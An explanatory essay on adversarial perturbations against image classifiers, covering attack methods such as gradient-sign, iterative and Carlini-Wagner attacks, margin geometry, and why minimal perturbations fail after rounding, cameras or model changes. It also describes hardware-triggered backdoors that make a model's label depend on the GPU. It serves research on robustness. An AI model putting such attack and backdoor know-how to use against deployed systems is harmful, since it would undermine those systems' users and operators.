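# Why minimal adversarial perturbations often fail outside the computer, and how much margin approximate training needs

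## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is, and what the argument claims

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input calculated to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier that had named the object correctly now names something else. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such images for deep neural networks in 2014, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the problem back to work from 2004 on spam filters, which a few well-chosen changes of wording could defeat.

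A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input, by a stated measure of size, that makes a model misclassify it. Minimal perturbations often stop working when someone prints and photographs the altered image or tries it on a different model. The simplest explanation is that the altered input lies so close to the boundary of the correct class that a small disturbance can move it back into that class.

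### Scores, boundaries and margins

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the widely studied Inception v3 network, has 268,203 such numbers. The network computes a raw score for every class, called the logit and written Z(x)ᵢ for class i. A last operation, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ). The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the classifier's answer, the class with the highest logit, is also the most probable class.

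The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. An input's margin is its distance from that boundary, which can be measured in two ways. The input margin is the length of the shortest change to x that reaches the boundary. The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive on the correct side of the boundary and negative on the wrong side. A defender wants the logit margin to be large and positive for every input the model will receive, while an attacker wants it to be large and negative for the altered input.

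The logit margin takes one run of the model to compute, whereas the input margin requires a search. For some robustly trained models, the logit margin is a workable stand-in for the input margin. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that even the 99th percentile of the logit margins of adversarial examples fell well below the threshold for flagging an input as fragile. But logits have no fixed scale, so the same logit margin can correspond to very different input margins in different networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined defensive distillation, a training procedure proposed as a defense. The summed absolute size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, yet the average change that pushed a handwritten digit into a randomly chosen wrong class grew only from 1.76 to 2.2.

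Two measures of a perturbation's size are most common in the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Perturbations with nearly the same L2 length can have very different L∞ sizes. Changing every value of an Inception picture by one grey level out of 255 gives an L2 length of about 2.0 and an L∞ size of 0.004. Changing just four values from 0 to 1 also gives an L2 length of 2.0, but an L∞ size of 1. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that an attack may use or that a defender trains a model to withstand. For the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight grey levels up or down.

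### How attackers calculate a perturbation

The one-step gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a classifier means reducing a cost J that measures its error. The gradient of J with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the cost. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts all values at once by the full budget:

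x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where y is the correct class.

Such tiny shifts work because they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with average weight size m. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n. For an Inception picture, shifting every pixel value by one grey level moves such a score about a thousand times as much as changing one pixel value of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since its expected effect on the sum is zero.

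Researchers dispute how well this linear account describes real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in the same linear region of the network, and found that they do not. Moving in the gradient-sign direction crossed more region boundaries than moving in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. I think these findings are compatible, since a path can cross many small linear regions while the logit climbs at a nearly steady rate. The linear explanation is wrong if taken strictly, but it is a good enough approximation for most of the geometry that follows.

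The iterative attack replaces the single large step with many small ones. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new position and clips the total change back to the budget. Projected gradient descent is the standard attack of this kind. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks for testing robustness, two of which refine the same idea. Iterating helps a lot when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, with a wrong class drawn at random, the one-step method succeeded on 2% of images and the iterative one on 99%.

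Neither method says what the attacker is trying to optimise, and here two goals part ways. A smallest-change attack minimises the size of the perturbation δ on condition that the answer changes:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), where C is the classifier's answer.

A most-confident attack fixes the budget and then makes the error as decisive as it can:

maximise [highest wrong logit − correct logit] at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

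The solution to the first problem lies on the boundary or just beyond it. The solution to the second normally uses the whole budget to get as far into the wrong class as possible. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a parameter, κ, that moves its result from the first kind of solution toward the second. When κ is zero, the search gains nothing from raising the target class's logit above the highest other logit, so the penalty on size keeps the result at the boundary. When κ is 20, the search continues until the target class's logit leads by 20. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise describes results near the boundary at the default κ of zero and generally further away at higher values.

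Whether a perturbation counts as "minimal" also depends on the search algorithm. DeepFool, an earlier smallest-change method, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary of that simplified model and repeats until the answer flips. On Inception v3, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.91. Carlini and Wagner got the same kind of error with 0.32. DeepFool's perturbations were therefore nearly three times longer than necessary, so some published "minimal" perturbations have a little margin by accident.

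### Why anyone studied the smallest change

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group began looking for the smallest change that would alter a deep network's answer in order to see what the network had learned, not to study security. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found almost nothing visible. A minimal perturbation measures a model's sensitivity. Biggio and Roli call the idea that adversarial examples ought to be minimal the main misconception in the field, because an attacker with a given freedom to modify the input would sensibly use it to make the error as confident as possible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) identified a standard set of rules behind well over fifty papers on defences: the starting image is drawn at random, the change must stay within ε, and any resulting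 error counts. It then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable, and found no compelling case. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the picture or re-film the screen, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (Olsson, 2019) argues that a puzzle can deserve study as an unsolved research problem without describing a threat. Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* makes much the same point about a picture of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole. Nobody needs protection from that error, but it reveals something basic about how these models behave. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, likewise defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may bear on security later.

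### Small in size, fine in structure

People use "minimal" or "subtle" for two separate properties of a perturbation: its size, as measured by a norm, and its structure, meaning whether the pattern varies from pixel to pixel or changes slowly across the picture. Norms do not depend on how the changes are arranged. A perturbation that alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 0.1, like a chessboard, has the same L∞ and L2 norms as one that raises every pixel by 0.1. If a camera is far enough away that each of its pixels averages a two-by-two block of the original, the chessboard pattern cancels out but the uniform shift remains.

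Norms match human perception no better. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce images that are equally far from an original in L2 but look dramatically different from one another. They also note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, is a large change in every such norm for most images.

Confusing a perturbation's length with the fineness of its pattern makes it easy to misread a failed attack. If blur removes a perturbation, the perturbation may have been too short, too finely patterned, or both. A long but finely patterned perturbation can fail in front of a camera, and may still fail at double the strength. Only a failure caused by shortness is direct evidence about margin.

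### Where an effect can get lost

"Transfer" also has two meanings. In digital-to-physical transfer, an attack computed on image files still works after someone has made it into an object and a camera has captured it. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which alter pixels after imaging, from physical attacks, which alter the scene or interfere with the camera itself. The imaging chain is everything between the designed pattern and the model's input. According to the survey, the lens and the image sensor processor distort the pattern, and so do changes of distance, angle and light. Digital perturbations tend to be faint and to cover the whole picture, which makes them hard for a camera to capture clearly, so designers of physical attacks usually make their perturbations visible.

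In model-to-model transfer, which involves no camera, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) relates success to how steeply the target's loss changes with its input, how closely the two models' gradients align, and how much the substitute's loss surface varies. The paper also treats it as widely accepted that high-confidence attacks transfer better than minimum-distance ones, and its experiments use only high-confidence attacks. Transfer can fail even between closely related models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier in the ordinary way and another by adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs recomputed as the model learns. An ordinary network of this kind misread 89.4% of the one-step examples computed on itself, but the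 ordinary model misread only 40.9% of those computed on its adversarially trained counterpart.

A perturbation can also fool the model yet gain the attacker little or nothing, because the system around the model handles the error. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs blow over in the wind and that no detector finds all of them, so the designers of a self-driving car must already plan for missed stop signs. They similarly question whether altering a number plate would help a driver escape traffic fines, since a failed reading may only send the photograph to a human reviewer.

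### The argument in four steps

1. The calculation approximates reality. Whoever computes a perturbation works with a model, an image format and a set of viewing conditions that differ somewhat from the real ones.
2. A minimal perturbation leaves no room for error. It stops at the boundary, so its margin on the far side is close to zero.
3. Minimal perturbations therefore tend to fail outside the calculation.
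4. Whatever has to work in reality, an attack or a defence, needs a margin larger than the error of the approximation behind it.

The first two steps already have consequences inside the computer. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the optimiser's output must be rounded. Rounding rarely matters for a one-step attack with ε = 0.1. But their L∞ attack on Inception v3 needed a perturbation of only about 0.004, or one grey level, and rounding can shift a value by half of that. Where rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

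Step 3 includes the words "tend to" because a disturbance can just as well push an input deeper into the wrong class. The outcome depends on how large the part of the disturbance pointing back across the boundary is compared with the margin. Step 4 is the most ambitious claim. It also applies in reverse to defenders, who will overestimate a model's safety if they train or test it against an attack that finds only approximately the worst perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later, stronger evaluations showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

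Different evidence bears on different steps. Geometry can establish step 2, given some assumptions about the shape of the boundary. Laboratory tests that vary one factor at a time, such as the printer, the image compression, the chip or the substitute model, measure the errors in step 1 and how often step 3 holds. Attacks optimised over many simulated viewing conditions test step 4 from the attacker's side, because adding margin should restore the effect if a lack of margin caused the failures. Outdoor measurements test step 4 more severely, under conditions that nobody simulated, and experiments on robust training test it from the defender's side. Results from complete vehicles are the hardest to assign to a step. When a car stops correctly at a doctored sign, the camera may have blurred the pattern, the network may differ from the one the attacker used, or the driving software may have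 discounted a single wrong reading. In the last case, a larger margin at the model's input might have changed nothing.

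## Theory: why an input just across the boundary is easily pushed back

The argument is easiest to check on a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, because its boundary is flat and every distance has an exact formula. The score is s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant. The classifier is right when s is positive and wrong when s is negative. If w has length 1, the score equals the signed distance from x to the boundary. The unit of length is chosen so that the clean input has distance 1 and score 1.

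The shortest way across the boundary is directly opposite to w. A perturbation of length 1 in that direction brings the input exactly to the boundary, and one of length 1 + κ moves it a distance κ past the boundary, to a score of −κ. The parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack has the same purpose, but it is a lead in logits rather than a distance.

Between the attacker's design and the model's input comes the imaging chain. Suppose that it weakens the perturbation, so that only a fraction a of the intended effect on the score arrives. Suppose also that it adds random disturbances, which shift the score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model then computes

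s = 1 − a(1 + κ) + σZ,

where Z is a standard normal random number. The error survives if this score is still negative, which happens when Z is smaller than (a(1 + κ) − 1)/σ. Therefore

P(the error survives) = Φ((a(1 + κ) − 1) / σ),

where Φ(t), the normal cumulative distribution, is the probability that Z falls below t. Experimenters usually report the opposite figure, the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that a model classifies correctly again after a transformation.

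Invented numbers can illustrate the formula. A minimal perturbation (κ = 0) that arrives at full strength (a = 1) survives with probability Φ(0), or 50%, because the input sits on the boundary and noise is equally likely to push it either way. If only 70% of the effect arrives (a = 0.7) and σ is 0.2, the input stops 0.3, or 1.5 standard deviations, short of the boundary, and survival drops to about 7%. For 95% survival under the same conditions, a(1 + κ) must equal 1 + 1.645 × 0.2, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.9 times the minimum. A factor of 1.43 makes up for the weakening, and the remaining factor of about 1.33 is margin against noise.

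The table gives survival for perturbations of four lengths, in multiples of the minimum. These values are illustrations too, not measurements.

| Share arriving (a) | Noise (σ) | Length 1.0 | Length 1.2 | Length 1.5 | Length 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 50% | 84% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 7% | 21% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | <0.1% | <0.1% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |

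In this model, only a systematic loss can bring the survival of a minimal perturbation below one half; noise alone cannot, however strong it is. Once there is such a loss, more noise helps the attacker. With a = 0.7 and κ = 0, survival is 7% at σ = 0.2 but 38% at σ = 1, because stronger noise more often pushes the input back to the adversarial side of the boundary. So if nearly all minimal perturbations fail in a test, the linear model suggests systematic distortion rather than random noise as the cause.

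### How little random noise moves the score

The grain of a photograph hardly affects the score when the picture has many pixels. Suppose the noise has length r and points in a random direction in d dimensions. Its squared length r² is spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, and only the part along w changes the score. The typical shift is therefore r/√d.

For Inception v3 pictures, √d is about 518. Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level in every value is over six times as long as Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation of 0.32, yet it shifts a linear score by 0.004. Dividing this shift by a clean distance of 0.32 gives a σ of about 0.012, so an overshoot of 2% is enough for 95% survival. Even with noise of ten grey levels, which makes a picture visibly grainy, an overshoot of 20% is enough.

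Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general form of this comparison. They considered an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen patterns. On a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that succeeds under this restriction is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. This is because the projection of w onto a random m-dimensional subspace has about m/d of w's squared length, so the attacker's best available direction is about √(m/d) times as effective as the best unrestricted one. With one random pattern, the factor is √d, or roughly 400 for the ImageNet photographs in their experiments.

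Real networks fit the rule well. Fawzi and colleagues divided the measured ratio by the predicted one for four networks, from a small digit classifier to the larger VGG-19, using 1,000 images for each. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, the comparison stops at m = d/100, where the predicted factor is only 10. For a single random pattern, the evidence is mainly the proof, which requires a very flat boundary.

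The survival formula can also be solved for the distance to the boundary, given the error rate under noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this for a linear classifier. If the classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong, and the noise in each value has standard deviation σ, the boundary lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical sample of that noise has length 5.54, more than twenty times that distance. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, a gradient attack found errors mostly near the predicted distances. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with a boundary further away than its performance under noise implied.

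### Models that look stable

Testing a model with random perturbations can make it look safe even when small, chosen perturbations fool it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. For every test image the network classified correctly, they searched along the gradient of the loss for the shortest step that changed the answer. In the median problem, they found one for 90% of the images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. At up to twice the length of the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times.

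The gap was wider for larger pictures. The attack succeeded on 94% of ImageNet pictures against a ResNet50 network and on 97% against VGG-19. Random perturbations up to ten times as long changed the answer for only 2.5% and 1.4%, respectively, of the pictures where the attack succeeded, even with 2,000 attempts at each.

The mathematics behind this is a bound on the chance that noise crosses a flat boundary. If an input lies at distance D from the boundary and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r, the chance is at most

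½(1 − D²/r²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 images and noise ten times as long as D, this probability is about one in ten million. Two thousand attempts should then succeed on at most 0.02% of images, far below the 41% that Sutton and colleagues measured. Their search probably overstated the distances, since it tried only one direction per image. If the true distances were shorter by a factor of 1.6, a flat boundary would produce roughly 41%. Curvature of the boundary may also contribute to the gap.

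The same bound applies to an input that an attacker has moved across the boundary, with D replaced by the overshoot κ. In 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the overshoot will almost never restore the correct answer. When κ is zero, the high dimension no longer helps the attacker, and noise of any size has a one-half chance of restoring the correct answer.

Sutton and colleagues analyse a related case, in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball and meet without a gap. In high dimensions, nearly all points in each half lie close to the flat face where the classes meet, so ordinary data are near the boundary, just as minimally altered inputs are. The chance that noise changes the answer therefore does not shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grows, whereas with a fixed gap between the classes it shrinks exponentially.

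They also connect their results to the known fragility of adversarial examples in real environments. They argue that random noise will very rarely repair an attacked image, although a small, suitable change can, so natural changes to a picture must act differently from random noise. This argument holds for perturbations that overshoot the boundary somewhat, but random noise alone is enough to explain the fragility of those that stop almost exactly on it.

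### Distortion with a pattern

The √d protection requires noise with no preferred direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to noise whose values vary together. If a share q of the noise's variance lies along w, the length of noise needed to change the answer is about 1/√q times the distance to the boundary. Evenly spread noise has q = 1/d, so the factor is √d. The factor is 10 if 1% of the variance lies along w, and 1 if all of it does. A change of exposure or a colour cast moves thousands of pixel values together, so its effects on the score need not cancel out.

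The perturbation itself can suffer more from the imaging chain than from any added noise. If the chain turns a perturbation δ into Tδ, then

a = (w·Tδ) / (w·δ).

Suppose that w has the same pattern as the chessboard perturbation. Reducing the perturbation's contrast to 70% of its original value gives a = 0.7. Averaging over two-by-two blocks gives a = 0. A sideways shift of one pixel swaps the raised and lowered values, so a = −1 and the perturbation pushes the input deeper into the correct class. Lengthening the perturbation does not help the attacker in the last two cases.

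The chain also changes the image of the object. If dim light leaves a fraction c of the clean input's score, the formula becomes Φ((a(1 + κ) − c)/σ). When a and c both equal 0.7, a minimal perturbation again survives half the time. Its survival therefore depends on whether the chain weakens it more than it weakens the evidence for the true class. This is likely when the perturbation has a fine pattern and the object is large and plainly shaped, such as a road sign, because blur removes the fine pattern and leaves the outline.

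When values are rounded to whole grey levels, *a* can depend on the size of the perturbation, because any change of less than half a level disappears. If an attacker spread a perturbation of length 0.32 evenly over an Inception picture, each value would change by about a sixth of a grey level, and rounding would erase the whole perturbation. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) derives the expected length of a perturbation after rounding. Rounding shortens perturbations that are small compared with the step between levels, and hardly affects the length of large ones. Doubling a very small perturbation can therefore more than double its effect after rounding.

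JPEG compression similarly rounds coefficients, which are the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the image. According to *Feature Distillation* (2018), which proposes a modified JPEG step as a defence, a rounding step larger than the change a perturbation makes to a coefficient ideally removes that change. But compression can amplify other parts of the same perturbation. If the image's own coefficient already lies near a rounding threshold, the perturbation can push it across, and the resulting change is larger than the one the attacker made.

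Changing the model can also reduce a perturbation's effect, and the same algebra applies. Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation against w, but the target model uses weights w′, also of length 1, and the clean input lies equally far from both boundaries. The effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and w′. At 60 degrees, a is 0.5 even without a camera. An experimenter who photographs a perturbation and shows it to a different model can't tell how much of the loss comes from the camera and how much from the model without testing each separately.

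### Where the flat picture breaks down

Real boundaries are curved. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 survey of adversarial robustness, shows slices through the space around a single image in which the boundary looks strongly bent in some directions and flat in others. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image.

In high dimensions, random noise runs almost entirely parallel to the boundary, so even slight curvature matters. Over a sideways distance r, a boundary with average curvature c bends by about ½cr². Noise long enough to reach a flat boundary at distance 1 has r = √d, so the boundary bends by about ½cd. This is small compared with the distance only if c is well below 2/d. The proof by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard therefore requires a very flat boundary. For one random pattern and an image of 150,000 values, the boundary's radius of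 curvature must be at least 750,000 times the distance to it. Fawzi and colleagues judged a milder condition plausible, the one for m = d/1000, based on two-dimensional slices of one network's boundary. That condition still requires a radius about 5,000 times the distance.

If the boundary's average curvature is not zero, noise is more likely to push a minimally perturbed input to one side than the other, so the 50% figure no longer holds. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and those few were largely the same across images. The average curvature was negative when measured from a natural image and positive when measured from a minimally perturbed one. This difference was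 consistent enough to tell the two kinds of image apart and to estimate the original label of a perturbed image.

The classifier was also more sensitive along the few curved directions, and noise confined to 200 of them changed many more answers than equally strong noise outside them. The component of adversarial perturbations in this small subspace was 60 to 64% of their length, compared with 25% for random noise. A camera distortion that favoured those directions would change far more answers than random noise of the same size.

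Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature with a corrected method and again found that average curvature tended to be negative in ordinarily trained networks. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images, so the flat approximation is worse where the survival formula uses it. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. They also searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary lay close to an image, and found that the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. The boundary usually stayed close between those directions as well. Adversarial inputs therefore occupy broad regions, and a distortion that turns a perturbation towards another of these directions may leave the image misclassified.

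The boundary with one class can look flat while another class lies much nearer. Ford and colleagues describe a panda photograph that a network classified as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies. The linear formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class was allowed, an attack found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

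A high score for the wrong class guarantees less margin than the linear model suggests. In a linear model, the distance from the boundary is proportional to the lead in logits. In a network, the distance is only guaranteed to be at least the lead divided by the steepest slope nearby. With a lead of 20 logits and a slope of up to 200 logits per unit of length, the correct class could begin 0.1 units away. Some perturbations work only with an exact combination of pixel values, so the model may be confidently wrong at that point but right a fraction of a grey level to the side. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version, which suggests that their attacks are not usually this fragile. But their finding describes only that line, and the imaging chain rarely moves an input along it.

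A boundary can leave a wide margin in one norm and a thin one in another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers two classes that form concentric spheres. The boundary that keeps the greatest possible L∞ distance from both classes comes closer to one of them in L2 than the best L2 boundary does, by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions. This matters for images captured by a camera because the camera's distortions aren't constrained by either norm.

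Many physical changes do not have the form of a small added perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists lighting, weather, rotation and scaling among the natural variations that a norm-bounded addition to the input cannot represent. Turning a sign by a few degrees, for example, greatly changes most pixel values along its edges. We can still summarise the result with values of a and σ, but only after measuring it, and the values for one angle may not hold for another.

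### Stronger and purpose-built perturbations

According to the theory, an attacker can still succeed by making the perturbation longer than the minimum. For 95% survival, its length must be (1 + 1.645σ)/a times the minimum. If a camera removes nine tenths of a perturbation's effect (a = 0.1) and σ = 0.2, the attacker needs about 13 times the minimum. The average minimum on Inception v3 is 0.32, so the required length is about 4.3, which an attacker could reach by changing every value by roughly two grey levels. That change would still be hard to see, though the calculation assumes that the linear model holds over that distance.

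When a is zero or negative, the attacker has to change the pattern instead. The √(d/m) rule roughly estimates how much larger the perturbation must then be. If only one in a hundred independent patterns passed through the camera intact, and these were typical of the whole, the smallest perturbation built from them would be about ten times the unrestricted minimum. The patterns that survive a camera are mostly smooth, so they are not a random selection, and the true factor could be higher or lower. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested another non-random restriction, allowing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, and still found a change, invisible to the eye, that made a network classify the picture as a pineapple.

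Margin also makes a perturbation less dependent on the exact picture for which the attacker computed it. In a model by Sutton and colleagues, the data of each class come from a ball of radius 1 and the boundary is flat. They give a lower bound on the probability that perturbations which push one input past the boundary by more than γ also work on another input of the same class. For uniformly distributed data with 3,072 dimensions, this probability is at least 38% when γ is 0.05 and at least about 96% when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0, the bound gives no guarantee. A camera never captures the same picture twice, so this margin helps an attacker even if the perturbation itself arrives undamaged.

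A defender learns little from a model's stability under random noise. Sutton and colleagues show that near a flat boundary, the number of random samples needed to find a single error grows exponentially with the dimension. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images lowered accuracy substantially and hardly reduced the share of images that could be attacked successfully. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moved the boundary further away on average. Both results can be true because Sutton's group counted any successful attack up to a length of 5, and a boundary can move back considerably and still lie within that range.

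## Controlled tests: hardware, image processing, printing and substitute models

An input almost exactly on the decision boundary can change its label under a disturbance far too small to see. The smallest disturbance researchers have tested is a change of computer chip. Two chips running the same model on the same image can compute slightly different logits because they add the same numbers in a different order.

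### The order of additions

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *CertiSum* (2026), which concerns training runs that must match bit for bit on different machines, gives the computed value of a + b as (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ depends on the two numbers and cannot exceed a limit set by the number format. Adding in a different order produces different intermediate sums, so the rounding errors differ.

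Every logit results from a long series of such sums, and each chip groups the terms to suit its own design. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) summed the squares of 10,000 numbers that all equal 0.01. The exact total is 1, but an Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU) returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

A discrepancy of this size changes a model's answer only when two options nearly tie. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) describes the same condition for language models, which choose the next word or word piece, and *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes it for medical images.

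Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how close to the decision boundary an input must be for the order of addition to change its label. Their classifier was a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, like the flat model of the theory. They started with inputs on the boundary and moved them away in steps of 10⁻¹². When they simulated different orders of addition, the score shifted by up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the label stopped changing once the input was 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary. In 1,000 repeated runs on an H100, where the processor's scheduling varied the order, the largest shift was about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ and the label stopped changing at 0.7 × 10⁻⁹. In both tests, the margin needed was about as large as the largest shift in the score.

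The absolute figures are puzzling because the group reports using double-precision arithmetic, which should have an error of no more than about 10⁻¹³ on a sum of this kind. But the relation between error and margin doesn't depend on the scale, and the group found the same behaviour in other number formats, with larger errors at lower precision.

They also obtained the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time by running a second program on the same GPU to bias the order of additions. This stopped working at 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary, where no order of additions changes the label.

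### Inputs whose label depends on the chip

In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) looked for images whose label would reveal which processor had run the model. They compared four processor types, one from AMD and three from Intel. They started with 400 test images from each of two collections and found a suitable altered version for 70.5% of the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each processor type produced a different label from the other three for some images. Most of the alterations distorted the picture no more than high-quality image compression does.

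These inputs are hard to find because each chip computes a slightly different boundary, and the input has to fall in the narrow strip between two of them. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) reports tests on batches of 100 inputs that a search had moved as close as it could to a tie between two labels. The label differed between processors for 48% of the handwritten digits, 12% of the clothing pictures and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so most inputs kept the same label even this close to the boundary. In one case where the label changed, an Intel processor labelled a digit 9, with a confidence of 0.49980018 against 0.49979922 for the runner-up, while an AMD processor labelled it 4.

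Möller, Imgrund and colleagues altered the model instead of the image, moving the model's boundary until it ran right beside the image. On five Nvidia GPUs and three kinds of image classifier, they could then make the label depend on the GPU in at least 94% of attempts on average, except for one pair of GPUs that gave identical results on one of the networks. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the change. With one network, moving the boundary alone produced conflicting labels in 56% of attempts, and adding small changes that enlarged the difference between the GPUs raised this to 96%.

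Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, constructed images that an unaltered model labels differently depending on which software library performs its matrix arithmetic. The images use only pixel values that an image file can hold.

Researchers constructed all of these limiting cases on purpose. In the examples from *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, the two processors' confidences differed by about a millionth, so a lead of one thousandth would have easily protected the label. The GPU-dependent labels of Möller and colleagues survived only tiny random changes to the image, up to about 1,000 times the smallest step the number format can represent, or at most a few hundredths of a grey level. They quickly disappeared as the changes grew, and any camera disturbs an image far more than these labels can survive. Engineers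 can also remove the cause by fixing the order of additions or by summing in a register wide enough that only the final total needs rounding.

The hardware tests therefore confirm the geometry but don't explain why attacks fail in practice. They show that an arbitrarily small error can change a label at the boundary, but that a very small margin is enough against hardware error.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

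A larger disturbance occurs when an attacker saves the altered picture as an ordinary image file, which holds only whole grey levels.

Even before that step, a search for the smallest change can stop too early. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) observed that their method often converged to a point on the boundary, where the label has not yet changed, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02. This overshoot moves the input across the boundary in the calculation, but they did not choose it to account for file formats or cameras.

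Rounding defeats far more adversarial images than it would if rounding errors behaved like random noise, in which case an overshoot of 2% would be plenty. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 published attack and verification tools with their default settings and counted how many adversarial images still worked after rounding. The success rate fell from 100% to 23% for DeepFool and from 100% to 10% for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The table shows some of their results.

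| Attack | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | handwritten digits | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Iterative attack in whole grey levels | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack (genetic search) | ImageNet | 100% | 91% |
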